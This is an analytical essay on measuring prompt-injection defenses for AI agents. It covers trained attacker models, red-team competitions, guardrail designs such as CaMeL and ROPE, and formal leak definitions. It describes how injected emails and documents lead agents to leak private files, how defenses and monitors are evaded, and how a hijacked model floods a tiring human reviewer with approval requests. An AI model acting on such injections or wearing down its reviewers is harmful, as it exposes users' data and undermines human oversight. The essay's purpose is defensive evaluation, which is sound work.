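OpenAI built GPT-Red partly to generate the new attacks that training needs. It trained GPT-Red alongside a variety of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task, so each side had to keep improving. This took compute on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which refine a model after it has learned from general text. OpenAI had earlier used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against its browser agent.

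The method has made models more resistant to prompt injection since the study of the 12 defenses. GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct injection benchmark as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of direct attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and these attacks now work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. Still, a success rate approaching 10% would be high for a class of attack the developer already knows about.

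Testers can check whether an attacker or a defense has learned something general by testing it on material held back from training. GPT-Red's large lead over human testers in attacks on GPT-5.1 came in scenarios and with goals it had not trained on. In a separate test, GPT-Red got a programming agent to leak data in more of the ten held-out data-theft scenarios than an ordinary GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had told to attack. These results are good evidence that GPT-Red is a capable attacker in general.

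Test results are weaker evidence for a defense when the attacker also supplied attacks for training it. OpenAI's 0.05% success rate per attempt for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol comes from environments held out of training, but the attacker was GPT-Red, which had supplied attacks for training the model. The model might have learned patterns specific to GPT-Red's attacks. Holding out the attacker as well, as OpenAI did for half of its fixed jailbreak set, is a stricter test. GPT-6 Astra's weaker results on the Gray Swan attacks suggest that holding out the attacker matters for prompt injection too.

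Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite, with people outperforming the search program. On a selected subset of their scenarios and defenses, the program succeeded 69% of the time. People succeeded every time, but that result pools hundreds of participants and counts a scenario as broken if any one of them broke it. GPT-Red is also much more expensive than the search program. For now, a convincing test needs both human and automated attackers, especially because human testers found weaknesses in OpenAI's dots agents that did not show up in GPT-Red's results.

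### A public competition and the benchmark made from it

Dziemian and colleagues recruited people on a larger scale, for a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

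Participants controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a file. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action to cause, but they had only one turn to cause it. Because real attackers rarely know so much, Dziemian and colleagues call the participants' success rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. That seems too strong, since the participants weren't the strongest possible attackers. GPT-Red later broke many more scenarios than people did on OpenAI's replica of the competition.

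The definition of success also lowers the rates. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user didn't reveal it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action about 16% of the time, and in just over half of those cases its reply also met the second condition. For a claim about leaked files, the 16% is the relevant figure, because the files have leaked even if the user finds out afterward.

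Successes rose roughly in line with attempts on every model, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test that uses attacks found on weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

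Dziemian and colleagues made a benchmark from up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. Most had succeeded against the weaker models. Success rates on the benchmark were much higher than in the competition, up to 53%, because every attack had already worked at least once. For the later version that Anthropic reports, Gray Swan removed duplicates and then selected the attacks that worked on several models.

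Selecting attacks for transfer finds ones that are likely to work on untested models, but it tends to leave out attacks that work on only one model, which a determined attacker would still use. The benchmark's attacks are unusually strong, but the benchmark is static once Gray Swan has fixed the list. The organizers regularly run new competitions to replace outdated attacks.

### Thousands of attacks, few strategies

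The number of successful attacks collected can overstate how thorough the testing was, though developers sometimes cite it as a sign of thoroughness. In the competition, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Counting successes would give 63 findings, even though a developer might stop all of these attacks by fixing the weakness they share.

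He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection produces a better defense. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks, then trained small open models on the successful attacks. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues then attacked the trained models with three methods that neither program had used, and recorded the worst result for each model on 40 new tasks:

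| Model and training method | Tasks broken after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks broken after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, copying correct behavior | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct behavior | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four settings. Zorz (2026) reported this result in November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, and cautioned that the test was small and used tasks that simple attacks had already broken. The caution is justified, because three of the four gaps are only one or two tasks, and a gap as large as 19 against 11 would occur about one time in ten even if the two collections were equally good. The study undermines the assumption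 that a larger collection makes a better defense, but it gives no reason to think that the defense is generally worse.

The proposed explanation is that both programs found a few strategies that worked and kept rewording them. Their built-in rewards for variety measured differences in wording, so a program could earn them without finding a new strategy. To check this, He and colleagues had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after an early stage. The team's own system, PIPETTE, reached about 0.60. It gives the attacker an extra reward for successes that earlier strategies don't explain.

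Models trained with PIPETTE also resisted attacks better. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of its ordinary tasks, up from 62% before training. These are small models, and PIPETTE changes the training method as well as the attacks, so the variety of attacks may not explain all of the improvement. OpenAI had earlier observed the underlying problem, which is that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work.

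*AutoPI* offers a way to report variety separately from success rate. It defines "coverage" as the share of techniques on a fixed list that succeeded at least once. An attacker who breaks every scenario in the same way has a high success rate but low coverage. Because the list is fixed, coverage can't reveal techniques that nobody has thought of, but it would at least show when 7,000 attacks were mostly the same one.

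Failed attacks are also weaker evidence when they repeat the same strategies. If 16,600 emails use only a handful of strategies, their failure mainly shows that the agent resists those strategies.

### What a failed attack campaign can support

Nasr and colleagues think the most an evaluation can do is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*". How strongly that failure supports the defense depends on whether the attacker would have found a weakness if there was one.

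Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure for weighing evidence that is near zero for weak evidence and 1 for the strongest, and we can apply it to single scenarios. Suppose the claim is that no attacker can break a given scenario, and the evidence is that one attacker failed to. The attacker is certain to fail if the claim is true, but may also fail if it is false. The search program in the 2025 study missed 31% of the scenarios that people broke, so its failure to break a scenario scores (1 − 0.31) / (1 + 0.31), or about 0.53, which is moderate evidence.

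The earlier Shade does far worse on Sonnet 5. The stronger version broke 36 of the 40 scenarios, and the earlier one broke at most seven of those, so it missed at least 81% of them. A failure by the earlier version in a scenario scores no more than 0.11. Its success rate of 0.3% per attempt was almost no evidence of security, though a reader would probably have thought it good evidence.

In both cases, the attacker's weakness became clear only when a better attacker tried. A tester can get some warning of this weakness by running the same attacks with the defense turned off. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Fable 5.1 without safeguards worked in only ten of 110 scenarios. None worked later with auto mode, but that provides little evidence about auto mode's effectiveness in the other 100 scenarios, where the same attacks had already failed without it.

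A failed campaign can support a claim of this form: attackers with a stated knowledge, access and budget did not break this version of the system in these scenarios. To reach a claim about next year's attackers, the company needs a side-claim that they will be no stronger than the ones in the test. A critic can challenge that side-claim only if the case describes the attacker in enough detail. For two of the tests above, the record might look like this:

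| What to record | Stronger Shade, coding | Public competition |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A trained program that also draws on human insights | 464 people competing for prizes |
| Knowledge | The 40 test scenarios | The conversation so far and the exact harmful action, but not the full tool definitions |
| Feedback | The model's responses | The agent's responses, and a verdict on request |
| Budget | 200 attempts per scenario | About 272,000 attempts, unevenly spread over models and scenarios |
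| Earlier practice | The same scenarios, against earlier Claude models | Varied; participants could adapt attacks from one model to another |
| Stopping rule | After 200 attempts | When the competition closed |
| Success | The model follows an injected instruction | The harmful action, in most scenarios with a reply that doesn't reveal it |

The company with the email assistant could ask its supplier for a column like these and compare it with the attackers it expects. If it expects outsiders who can practice on their own accounts, a test in which the attacker got no feedback wouldn't be enough.

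The record also needs the date, the exact configuration and the scoring method, since mistakes in these can change the result without anyone noticing. Gray Swan found that some runs labeled "without thinking" in Anthropic's earlier system cards had used thinking. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand because automated graders can be fooled. When a campaign has no reported successes, the tester has to check the failures instead, in case the grader missed a leak.

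## What can deterministic guardrails guarantee?

A failed attack campaign supports a claim only about attackers like those tested. A deterministic guardrail can support a stronger claim because it can refuse a tool call without detecting the attack behind it. Its guarantee is only as good as its rule for refusing calls.

### Four mechanisms in the email assistant

The simplest guardrail is a list of permitted tools. The software runs a call only if the tool is on the list. To summarize the morning's mail, the assistant needs only the inbox tool, so the list contains nothing else. The stranger's email may still lead the model to request the private files, but the software won't run that call. A "fence" can also shorten the list during a task, by removing the sensitive tools as soon as the assistant reads anything an outsider could have written.

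Permissions don't help when the user's own request requires a sensitive tool. In that case, the software can lock the plan before the model reads any outside text. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The model uses only this request to plan two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. The software runs only those two calls. Instructions planted in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but they can change the text of the email, because it includes text from the calendar.

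A fixed plan also leaves a gap when an argument has to come from outside text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the budget file to the address in the latest email about the audit. The model doesn't know that address when it writes the plan, and a stranger may have sent the latest email. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, deals with this by labeling data with its origin:

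1. A "privileged" model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: find the email, extract the address, open the file, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. To extract the address, it gives the email to a "quarantined" model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable. The privileged model can refer to the variable by name but never sees its contents.
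4. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each value has labels for its sources, meaning where it came from, and its readers, meaning who may see it.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy, such as "send private data only to people who may already read it".

If the stranger's email tricks the quarantined model into returning the stranger's address, the program still runs as written until the last step. The interpreter then blocks the call because the stranger isn't among the file's permitted readers.

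FIDES (Costa et al., 2025) labels messages and tool results by trust and confidentiality. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes it as allowing a call only if the decision to make it rests on trusted input. If one label covers everything the model has read, a single email from a stranger makes every later decision untrusted, so FIDES blocks every later call.

The fourth mechanism is user confirmation of an exact call. The software sends only the message the user approved, with the same recipient, text and attachments, and any other message needs a new approval.

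### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues sort secure agent designs into six patterns. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
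| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers | Change the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools never sees outside text, which a model without tools reads for it | Corrupt the values that the second model returns |
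| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and hands outside text to models without tools | Corrupt the values that the program uses |
| Context-minimization | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

CaMeL follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds labels. Unlike the other patterns, context-minimization protects against instructions in the user's own prompt, including text the user pasted from elsewhere.

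The patterns limit some applications more than others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because outside text should rarely decide which actions it takes. Their safest design for a programming agent is much more restrictive. The agent sees outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most, and never sees the explanations or examples that programmers normally rely on. They analyze ten applications by argument, without testing attacks. They conclude that developers can secure agents built for a specific job, but that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model.

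### The form of the guarantee

A deterministic guardrail supports the claim that a stated action cannot occur, whatever the model outputs. For the claim to hold, the policy must forbid the action in terms that code can check, such as the tool, the recipient and the labels. The labels must be correct, the code must implement the policy, and every tool call must pass through that code.

This claim doesn't depend on the attacker. A stronger version of Shade, or 200 more attempts, can change the model's output but not what the code permits. The company therefore doesn't need a side-claim about how skilled next year's attackers will be, which was the weakest part of the argument for a learned defense.

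A fixed plan provides what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. An agent has this property if a plan based only on the user's instruction and other trusted information determines which tools run and in what order. Outside data can select between branches already in the plan but can't add new ones.

Labels can also support a guarantee about arguments. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail that accepts a sensitive argument, such as a payee, only if it comes from the user's request, an authenticated source the user named, or the user's own records. Which of these origins it allows depends on the task. They prove that a value found only in text an attacker could have written never reaches an argument restricted in this way. The proof assumes that the platform's records of origin are accurate, that the user's records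 contain only values of trusted origin, and that the developer's list of sensitive arguments is complete.

Rewording an injection provably can't change ROPE's decision about a given value, because the check never reads the injection. No learned detector offers this guarantee. Rewording can still change which calls the agent attempts, and the rule may permit some of them.

### A machine-checked definition of "secure"

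If the company wants to claim something broader, such as that injected emails can't leak the user's data, it needs to define a leak. The classical definition of security, noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's secrets. An assistant that uses the user's calendar to answer meeting requests fails this test even when it works as intended.

In November 2026, Dongol proposed comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same guardrails but has a model that never obeys outside text. Take two runs in which the attacker sends the same content but the user's secrets differ. If the attacker observes a difference, that pair of secrets leaks. The agent is "relatively secure" if

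pairs that leak from the real agent ⊆ pairs that leak from the reference agent.

The reference agent may leak a pair in response to a different email, since the attacker could have sent that one instead. This definition allows an injection that obtains the calendar, because an ordinary meeting request would have obtained it too. An injection that also obtains a password reset code is a real leak, because no email makes the reference agent reveal the code.

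Dongol applied the definition to 25 small example agents using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. The main result concerns a fence that, when the agent first reads untrusted content, permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. With this fence, every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the contents and order of the agent's messages. This holds for any model, provided that each injection triggers a single call and the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance.

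The fence has to remove the agent's email tool before the agent has read both the stranger's email and a secret. Otherwise, an injected call can send the secret before the tool is gone. The fence also makes the agent less useful, since an agent that loses its email tool on opening the inbox can't reply to the messages there.

Approval lets the assistant keep the tool, but the protection depends on exactly what the user approves. Suppose Alice approves a draft reply, and the software records this as permission for the next use of the email tool. If an injected instruction calls the tool first, the software sends Alice's private data to the attacker, then refuses her own reply because her approval has been used. If Alice approves the exact call instead, an injected call goes through only if it is identical to her reply. Dongol proves this version relatively secure at the level of message contents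 and order, assuming that injections call the email tool and the model doesn't keep obeying them forever. An attacker who can also time the messages might learn whether the private data matched the reply, because the message would leave one step early, but for most email this is a very small leak.

The results for labels are mixed. One example agent with CaMeL-style labels was secure whatever the quarantined model answered, but only because the check also blocked the honest reply. In another, the plan sent one of two harmless constants, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Every call passed the label check, but the choice of constant could reveal something about the user's notes. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to close this channel, but Dongol left that mode for future work.

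Relative security covers only leaks, not other harms such as deleted files. A guardrail that refuses every call satisfies the definition. The definition can also allow an injection to leak more than the plan does. Suppose the plan tells an outsider whether their guess matches the user's PIN. For any two PINs, some guess tells them apart, so the reference agent already leaks the difference between every pair. An agent therefore counts as secure even if an injection makes it send the whole PIN. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rejects this example, and agents with a fence satisfy both.

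### When agents call other agents

Guarantees for individual agents don't necessarily hold for a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL: a coordinator, a database reader and a notification agent. The coordinator treated the database's contents as untrusted, but when it delegated the last step, those contents became part of the notification agent's instructions. The notification agent then planned an extra email to an outsider, which leaked private data even though every agent followed its own plan.

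Across five models on a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. The rate fell to 0.0% with a new protocol that passes instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. A company that saw only the 0.2% would have little reason to suspect a flaw in the design, yet an attack written with the design in mind got through. For a deterministic defense, a low attack success rate is weaker evidence than an argument that covers every route the data can take.

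### What injected text can still do

Code can check where a message goes much more easily than whether it is true. Ma and colleagues classified the 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the agent's answer to the user included the attacker's choice of hotel, which involved no tool call. Another 21 mostly had the agent send harmful content, such as a bad link, to a recipient the user had chosen, such as a colleague. In the remaining seven, the user had left a sensitive argument entirely to a document that the attacker could edit.

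The design patterns limit how far false content spreads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a shopping assistant in which a separate model reads each product review. A malicious review can then exaggerate the merits of its own product but can't discredit the others. An ordinary fake review can also exaggerate a product's merits, so the AI system adds little to the risk.

A permitted tool may still do harm when it is called with the wrong arguments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that if an assistant's plan contains only "find files" and "move files", injected text may still get it to move sensitive files to a public drive. A reply to an outsider may also contain private information that the assistant collected earlier. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with CaMeL's label policy off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. These were apparently attacks that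 corrupt data without changing the plan. With the policy on, none succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

Even the plan can be too permissive. In the same tests, a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, which defeated the separation between the two models.

The fact that a guardrail is deterministic doesn't show much about how secure it is, because its policy may be mistaken. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four deterministic guardrails on 33 attack variants, each of which would do harm if nothing stopped it. A list of permitted tools let through 27, simple checks on the arguments let through 18, more careful checks let through six, and permissions tied to the user's specific task let through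 one.

In some systems a language model also writes the policy for each task, which makes that part a learned defense. ROPE has a model adjust its default rules after reading the user's request. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of cases with Claude Opus 4.8 in this role and in 5.8% with Gemini-3-Flash, which relaxed far more rules. Ma and colleagues could reduce the success rate to zero by ignoring every adjustment that relaxed a default, but with the cheaper models the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of its tasks, compared with 37% under Opus.

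**Mislabeled data.** Most systems trust whatever the user types, so they mislabel a stranger's text as trusted when the user pastes it in. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues point this out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), and add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it. Dongol notes that a calendar isn't a trusted source if outsiders can send invitations to it. Such a calendar could still be mislabeled because it may look like the user's own record.

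A guardrail can label the source of data correctly and still allow an attack. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) accepts an address as a destination if a tool returned it in a structured field, such as an email's sender, and it doesn't also appear in free text. This stops an injected email from naming some other address. But the address of an attacker who sends the email is in the sender field, so this check alone would allow a reply to the attacker with the files attached. Lim and colleagues state their guarantee only for attackers who control free text, and they separately test the case where the attacker is the sender.

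Users can start approving an agent's actions out of habit, and even an alert user may miss hidden characters in a long message. Reviewing an email by voice on a smartwatch is harder still. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn against skipping approval for email within the company. Requiring approval only for external email would prevent data from leaving, but an attacker could still email a coworker in the user's name, perhaps asking them to approve something.

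Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests at first and fewer as fatigue sets in. With no other guardrail, a hijacked model that kept submitting requests got a severe action approved in every episode, and in 93% of episodes even if the reviewer never tired. When the software allowed only one approval request per episode, the rate fell to 17%. The reviewer's behavior was assumed rather than measured in real people, but the simulation illustrates why code needs to limit the number of approval requests.

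### What guardrails cost

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, has 97 tasks for tool-using agents and 629 attack cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark whose tasks require the agent to change its plans as it works. The table compares agents with and without guardrails. Attack success rates are per attack case or episode.

| Guardrail and test | Attacks, without | Attacks, with | Tasks completed, without | Tasks completed, with |
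|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | Not stated | None within its threat model | 84% | 77% |
| Progent, part of AgentDojo, 7-billion-parameter model | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| ROPE, AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 49.6% | 0.3% | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| Task-specific permissions, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 66% | 1.3% | 50% | 71% |
| Task-specific permissions, 7-billion-parameter model | 86% | 7.7% | 99% | 99% |

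CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points looks modest, though Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. On other tasks the loss is severe. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks with any of the four models they tried, presumably because a program written in advance can't adapt to what the agent finds. On newly generated attack cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL let 2.5% of attacks succeed and completed 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that relies on a language model, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of tasks. Every reported percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. CaMeL would then have let one attack succeed and PromptArmor three, a difference that could easily be chance, but the difference in completed tasks is far too large for that.

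The performance penalty may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the penalty of their multi-agent version of CaMeL was smaller with more capable models and modest with the strongest. Most of the other tests cited in this section used small or old models.

Better models can't stop guardrails from blocking some legitimate tasks, however. In one of ROPE's tests, a user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions inside. ROPE refused the payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered. A forged number would have had the same origin as a genuine one, so ROPE couldn't use origin to tell them apart. Of 411 task runs without an attack, 215 failed. ROPE had refused a call in 96 of the failed runs, and in 83 of those 96, the legitimate value came only from untrusted content.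 To pay such bills automatically, the company has to accept some risk or find an independent record of the payee.

#### Tests with adaptive attackers

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues argued that developers had tested guardrails of this kind mostly on fixed attacks, the same practice that had made learned defenses look strong. They tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the first eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications, and repeated everything three times. An attack written against Progent succeeded in 2.6% of cases, and the standard attack in 4.2%.

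This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one attack template, which they suggest may have been less persuasive to the agent than the standard one. In one of the three applications, no attack succeeded even without Progent. Progent's drawbacks are clearer, since its runs needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and task completion in the messaging application fell from 47.5% to 20.8% with attacks present.

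Ma and colleagues used an automated attacker that repeatedly rewrote its injections against the running defense. The rewriting made almost no difference against ROPE, but against DRIFT, which has a language model judge whether actions fit the user's intent, it raised the attack success rate on one model from 7.1% to 28.5%. This is what one would expect if rewording helps only against the parts of a defense that read the attacker's text.

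#### The model as an untrusted component

The last two rows of the table come from the November 2026 study by Aljumaily and colleagues, who assume the model may do anything and rely on the code around it. They ran 13 tasks with two small open models and fixed attacks, giving 156 attack episodes for each pairing of model and defense. The larger model requested the attacker's action in 84% of episodes, and the task-specific permissions allowed it in 12 of the 156.

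All 12 successes came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a status report and the attacker wanted it to include a false statement about pressure. If the episodes were evenly spread across tasks, each task had 12, so the attack worked every time on this one. The 7.7% average doesn't describe this task or the others well. The study rates the outcome as low in severity because writing a file is a low-risk action, but a false pressure reading could matter a great deal at an industrial site.

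The study acknowledges that the good results elsewhere are partly due to its design, because the permissions matched the definition of an authorized action that the researchers used for scoring. A real company would have to write its rules without such a definition to work from. The smaller model completed more tasks with the guardrail than without it because the guardrail blocked the model's own mistakes.

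### How this evidence enters an assurance case

For the email assistant, the company could make the subclaim that no tool call sends data from private files to an address outside the company. Engineers can support the rule itself with a proof or a careful code review. Each of the assumptions behind it then becomes a side-claim with its own evidence:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
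| The policy covers every harmful route | It omits calendar invitations | Review of every tool and its arguments |
| The code follows the policy | It accepts an address that only resembles a company address | Proof or code review, and tests with unusual inputs |
| Every call passes through the check | The assistant has a browser that the software doesn't monitor | Inspection of the system, and attempts to reach tools by other routes |
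| Labels match the true origin of data | A pasted email counts as the user's own words | Tests with data of known origin |
| Outside text doesn't return after a fresh start | Stored memory brings an old email into a new session | Tests that plant a marked email and look for it later |
| Refusals reveal nothing | An error message shows an outsider what the assistant tried to send | Tests from the outsider's side |

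A mechanized proof applies to a mathematical model of the agent, so the company also needs a side-claim that its software matches the model. Dongol lists seven assumptions that a deployment must meet for the theorems to apply. Stored memory and unmonitored browsers, for example, can violate them. The disproof of each failed example gives two values of a secret, one attacker input and the observation that distinguishes the two values, which a tester can try on the real assistant.

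Tests of the assumptions have the same statistical limits as attack tests, and an attacker will look for the emails that the software mislabels. Testing is most useful for assumptions with a limited number of cases, such as whether each of a dozen tools goes through the check. After a change to the tools, the policy or the code, the company has to repeat the relevant review.

The subclaim does not cover false content in permitted messages, so the company still needs evidence of how well its learned defenses handle that risk.

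tairc's advice to record how far each attack got applies here too, because the calls that the guardrail refuses show what would happen without it. In the study with task-specific permissions, a new tool that bypassed the check would have exposed the user to something close to the larger model's 84%.

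## Can the failure rates of several defenses be multiplied?

Few deployers will rely on a single defense. The company's email assistant might run on a hardened model, with a probe that inspects incoming mail and a classifier that checks outgoing actions. If the probe and the classifier each miss 5% of attacks, multiplying the two rates implies that 0.25% get past both. This holds only when the classifier also misses 5% of the attacks that the probe misses. It may miss a larger share of them, since whatever hid them from the probe may hide them from the classifier too.

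### The joint failure rate

For any attack *a*, let *q*₁(*a*) be the probability that the first layer fails to stop it, and *q*₂(*a*) the same for the second layer. Averaged over all attacks, the probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = mean(*q*₁) × mean(*q*₂) + Cov(*q*₁, *q*₂).

The last term is the covariance of the two failure rates across attacks. It is positive if the attacks that get past one layer more often also tend to get past the other more often, and negative if they tend to get past the other less often.

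Suppose two layers each fail 0.1% of the time on 90% of attacks and half the time on the other 10%. Each layer's average failure rate is then 5.09%, and the product of the averages is about 0.26%. The true joint rate is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5%, nearly ten times as high. An attacker who identifies the 10% and sends only those attacks will get 25% of them through. If the 10% of attacks that each layer fails on half the time did not overlap, the averages would be the same but the joint rate would be about 0.01%.

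Multiplication is valid if the covariance is zero, for example because one layer fails equally often on every attack. The formula also assumes that, for a given attack, a chance failure in one layer doesn't make the other more likely to fail. Finally, each layer must be able to stop the attack alone. The two stages of Anthropic's action classifier don't meet this condition, because the second stage reviews only the actions the first has flagged, and the software blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The full classifier therefore misses more synthetic leaks than its first stage alone.

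### Programs that failed together

Software engineers had a similar argument in the 1980s about N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Its advocates expected programs written independently to fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on a million more. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If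 the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They failed together on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

The published counts also show how much the dependence varied from pair to pair:

| Programs | Failures of each in a million tests | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
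| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Program 20 had a failure rate below 0.1%, but it failed on every test that program 8 failed on, so it would have been useless as a backup for program 8. Programs 6 and 22 failed almost independently. In both pairs, the two authors were at different universities.

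Some of the shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. For instance, four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding then caused wrong answers in borderline cases.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained the year before why this should happen. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on input *x*. If two programs come from randomly chosen programmers, they both fail with probability

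mean(*θ*²) = mean(*θ*)² + variance(*θ*).

The variance is zero only if all inputs that occur in practice are equally hard. Programmers who never speak to each other will therefore still tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Because a variance is never negative, multiplying the failure rates in this model can understate the joint failure rate but never overstate it. Two probes trained in similar ways on similar attacks are in much the same position as these programmers.

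### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that better development methods would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

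Nearly five years after first presenting the experiment, Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. A vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, and many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. They could find no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had tested for independence on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected it. Nobody had yet shown by experiment whether better methods reduce joint failures, so that part of the criticism remained open.

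Redundancy greatly reduced failures in the experiment, and neither paper claims that it is useless. A single program failed on about 0.07% of tests, and a majority of three failed on about 0.004%. If the failures had been independent, the rate for three would have been about 0.0001%.

*Redundancy and diversity in security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) extends this reasoning to attacks, showing that some basic results about joint failure from safety engineering also apply to security. People often argue that redundancy without diversity is useless against a systematic attacker, because whatever beats one copy beats them all. The question has also become practical again for programs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions of a program now that language models write them cheaply.

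### Anthropic's two layers

Anthropic writes of the probes and the action classifier in auto mode that "an attack would have to defeat both independently to succeed". This could mean that an attack has to get past two separate checks, or that the two checks' failures are statistically independent. Only the second meaning would justify multiplying their failure rates.

The design gives some reason to expect low dependence between the two layers, because the classifier does not receive the tool results, so text that gets past the probe cannot also reach the classifier. But the layers may still share a weakness. An injected instruction close to the user's own task may get past the probe, and the classifier may then treat the resulting action as authorized. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having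 consented.

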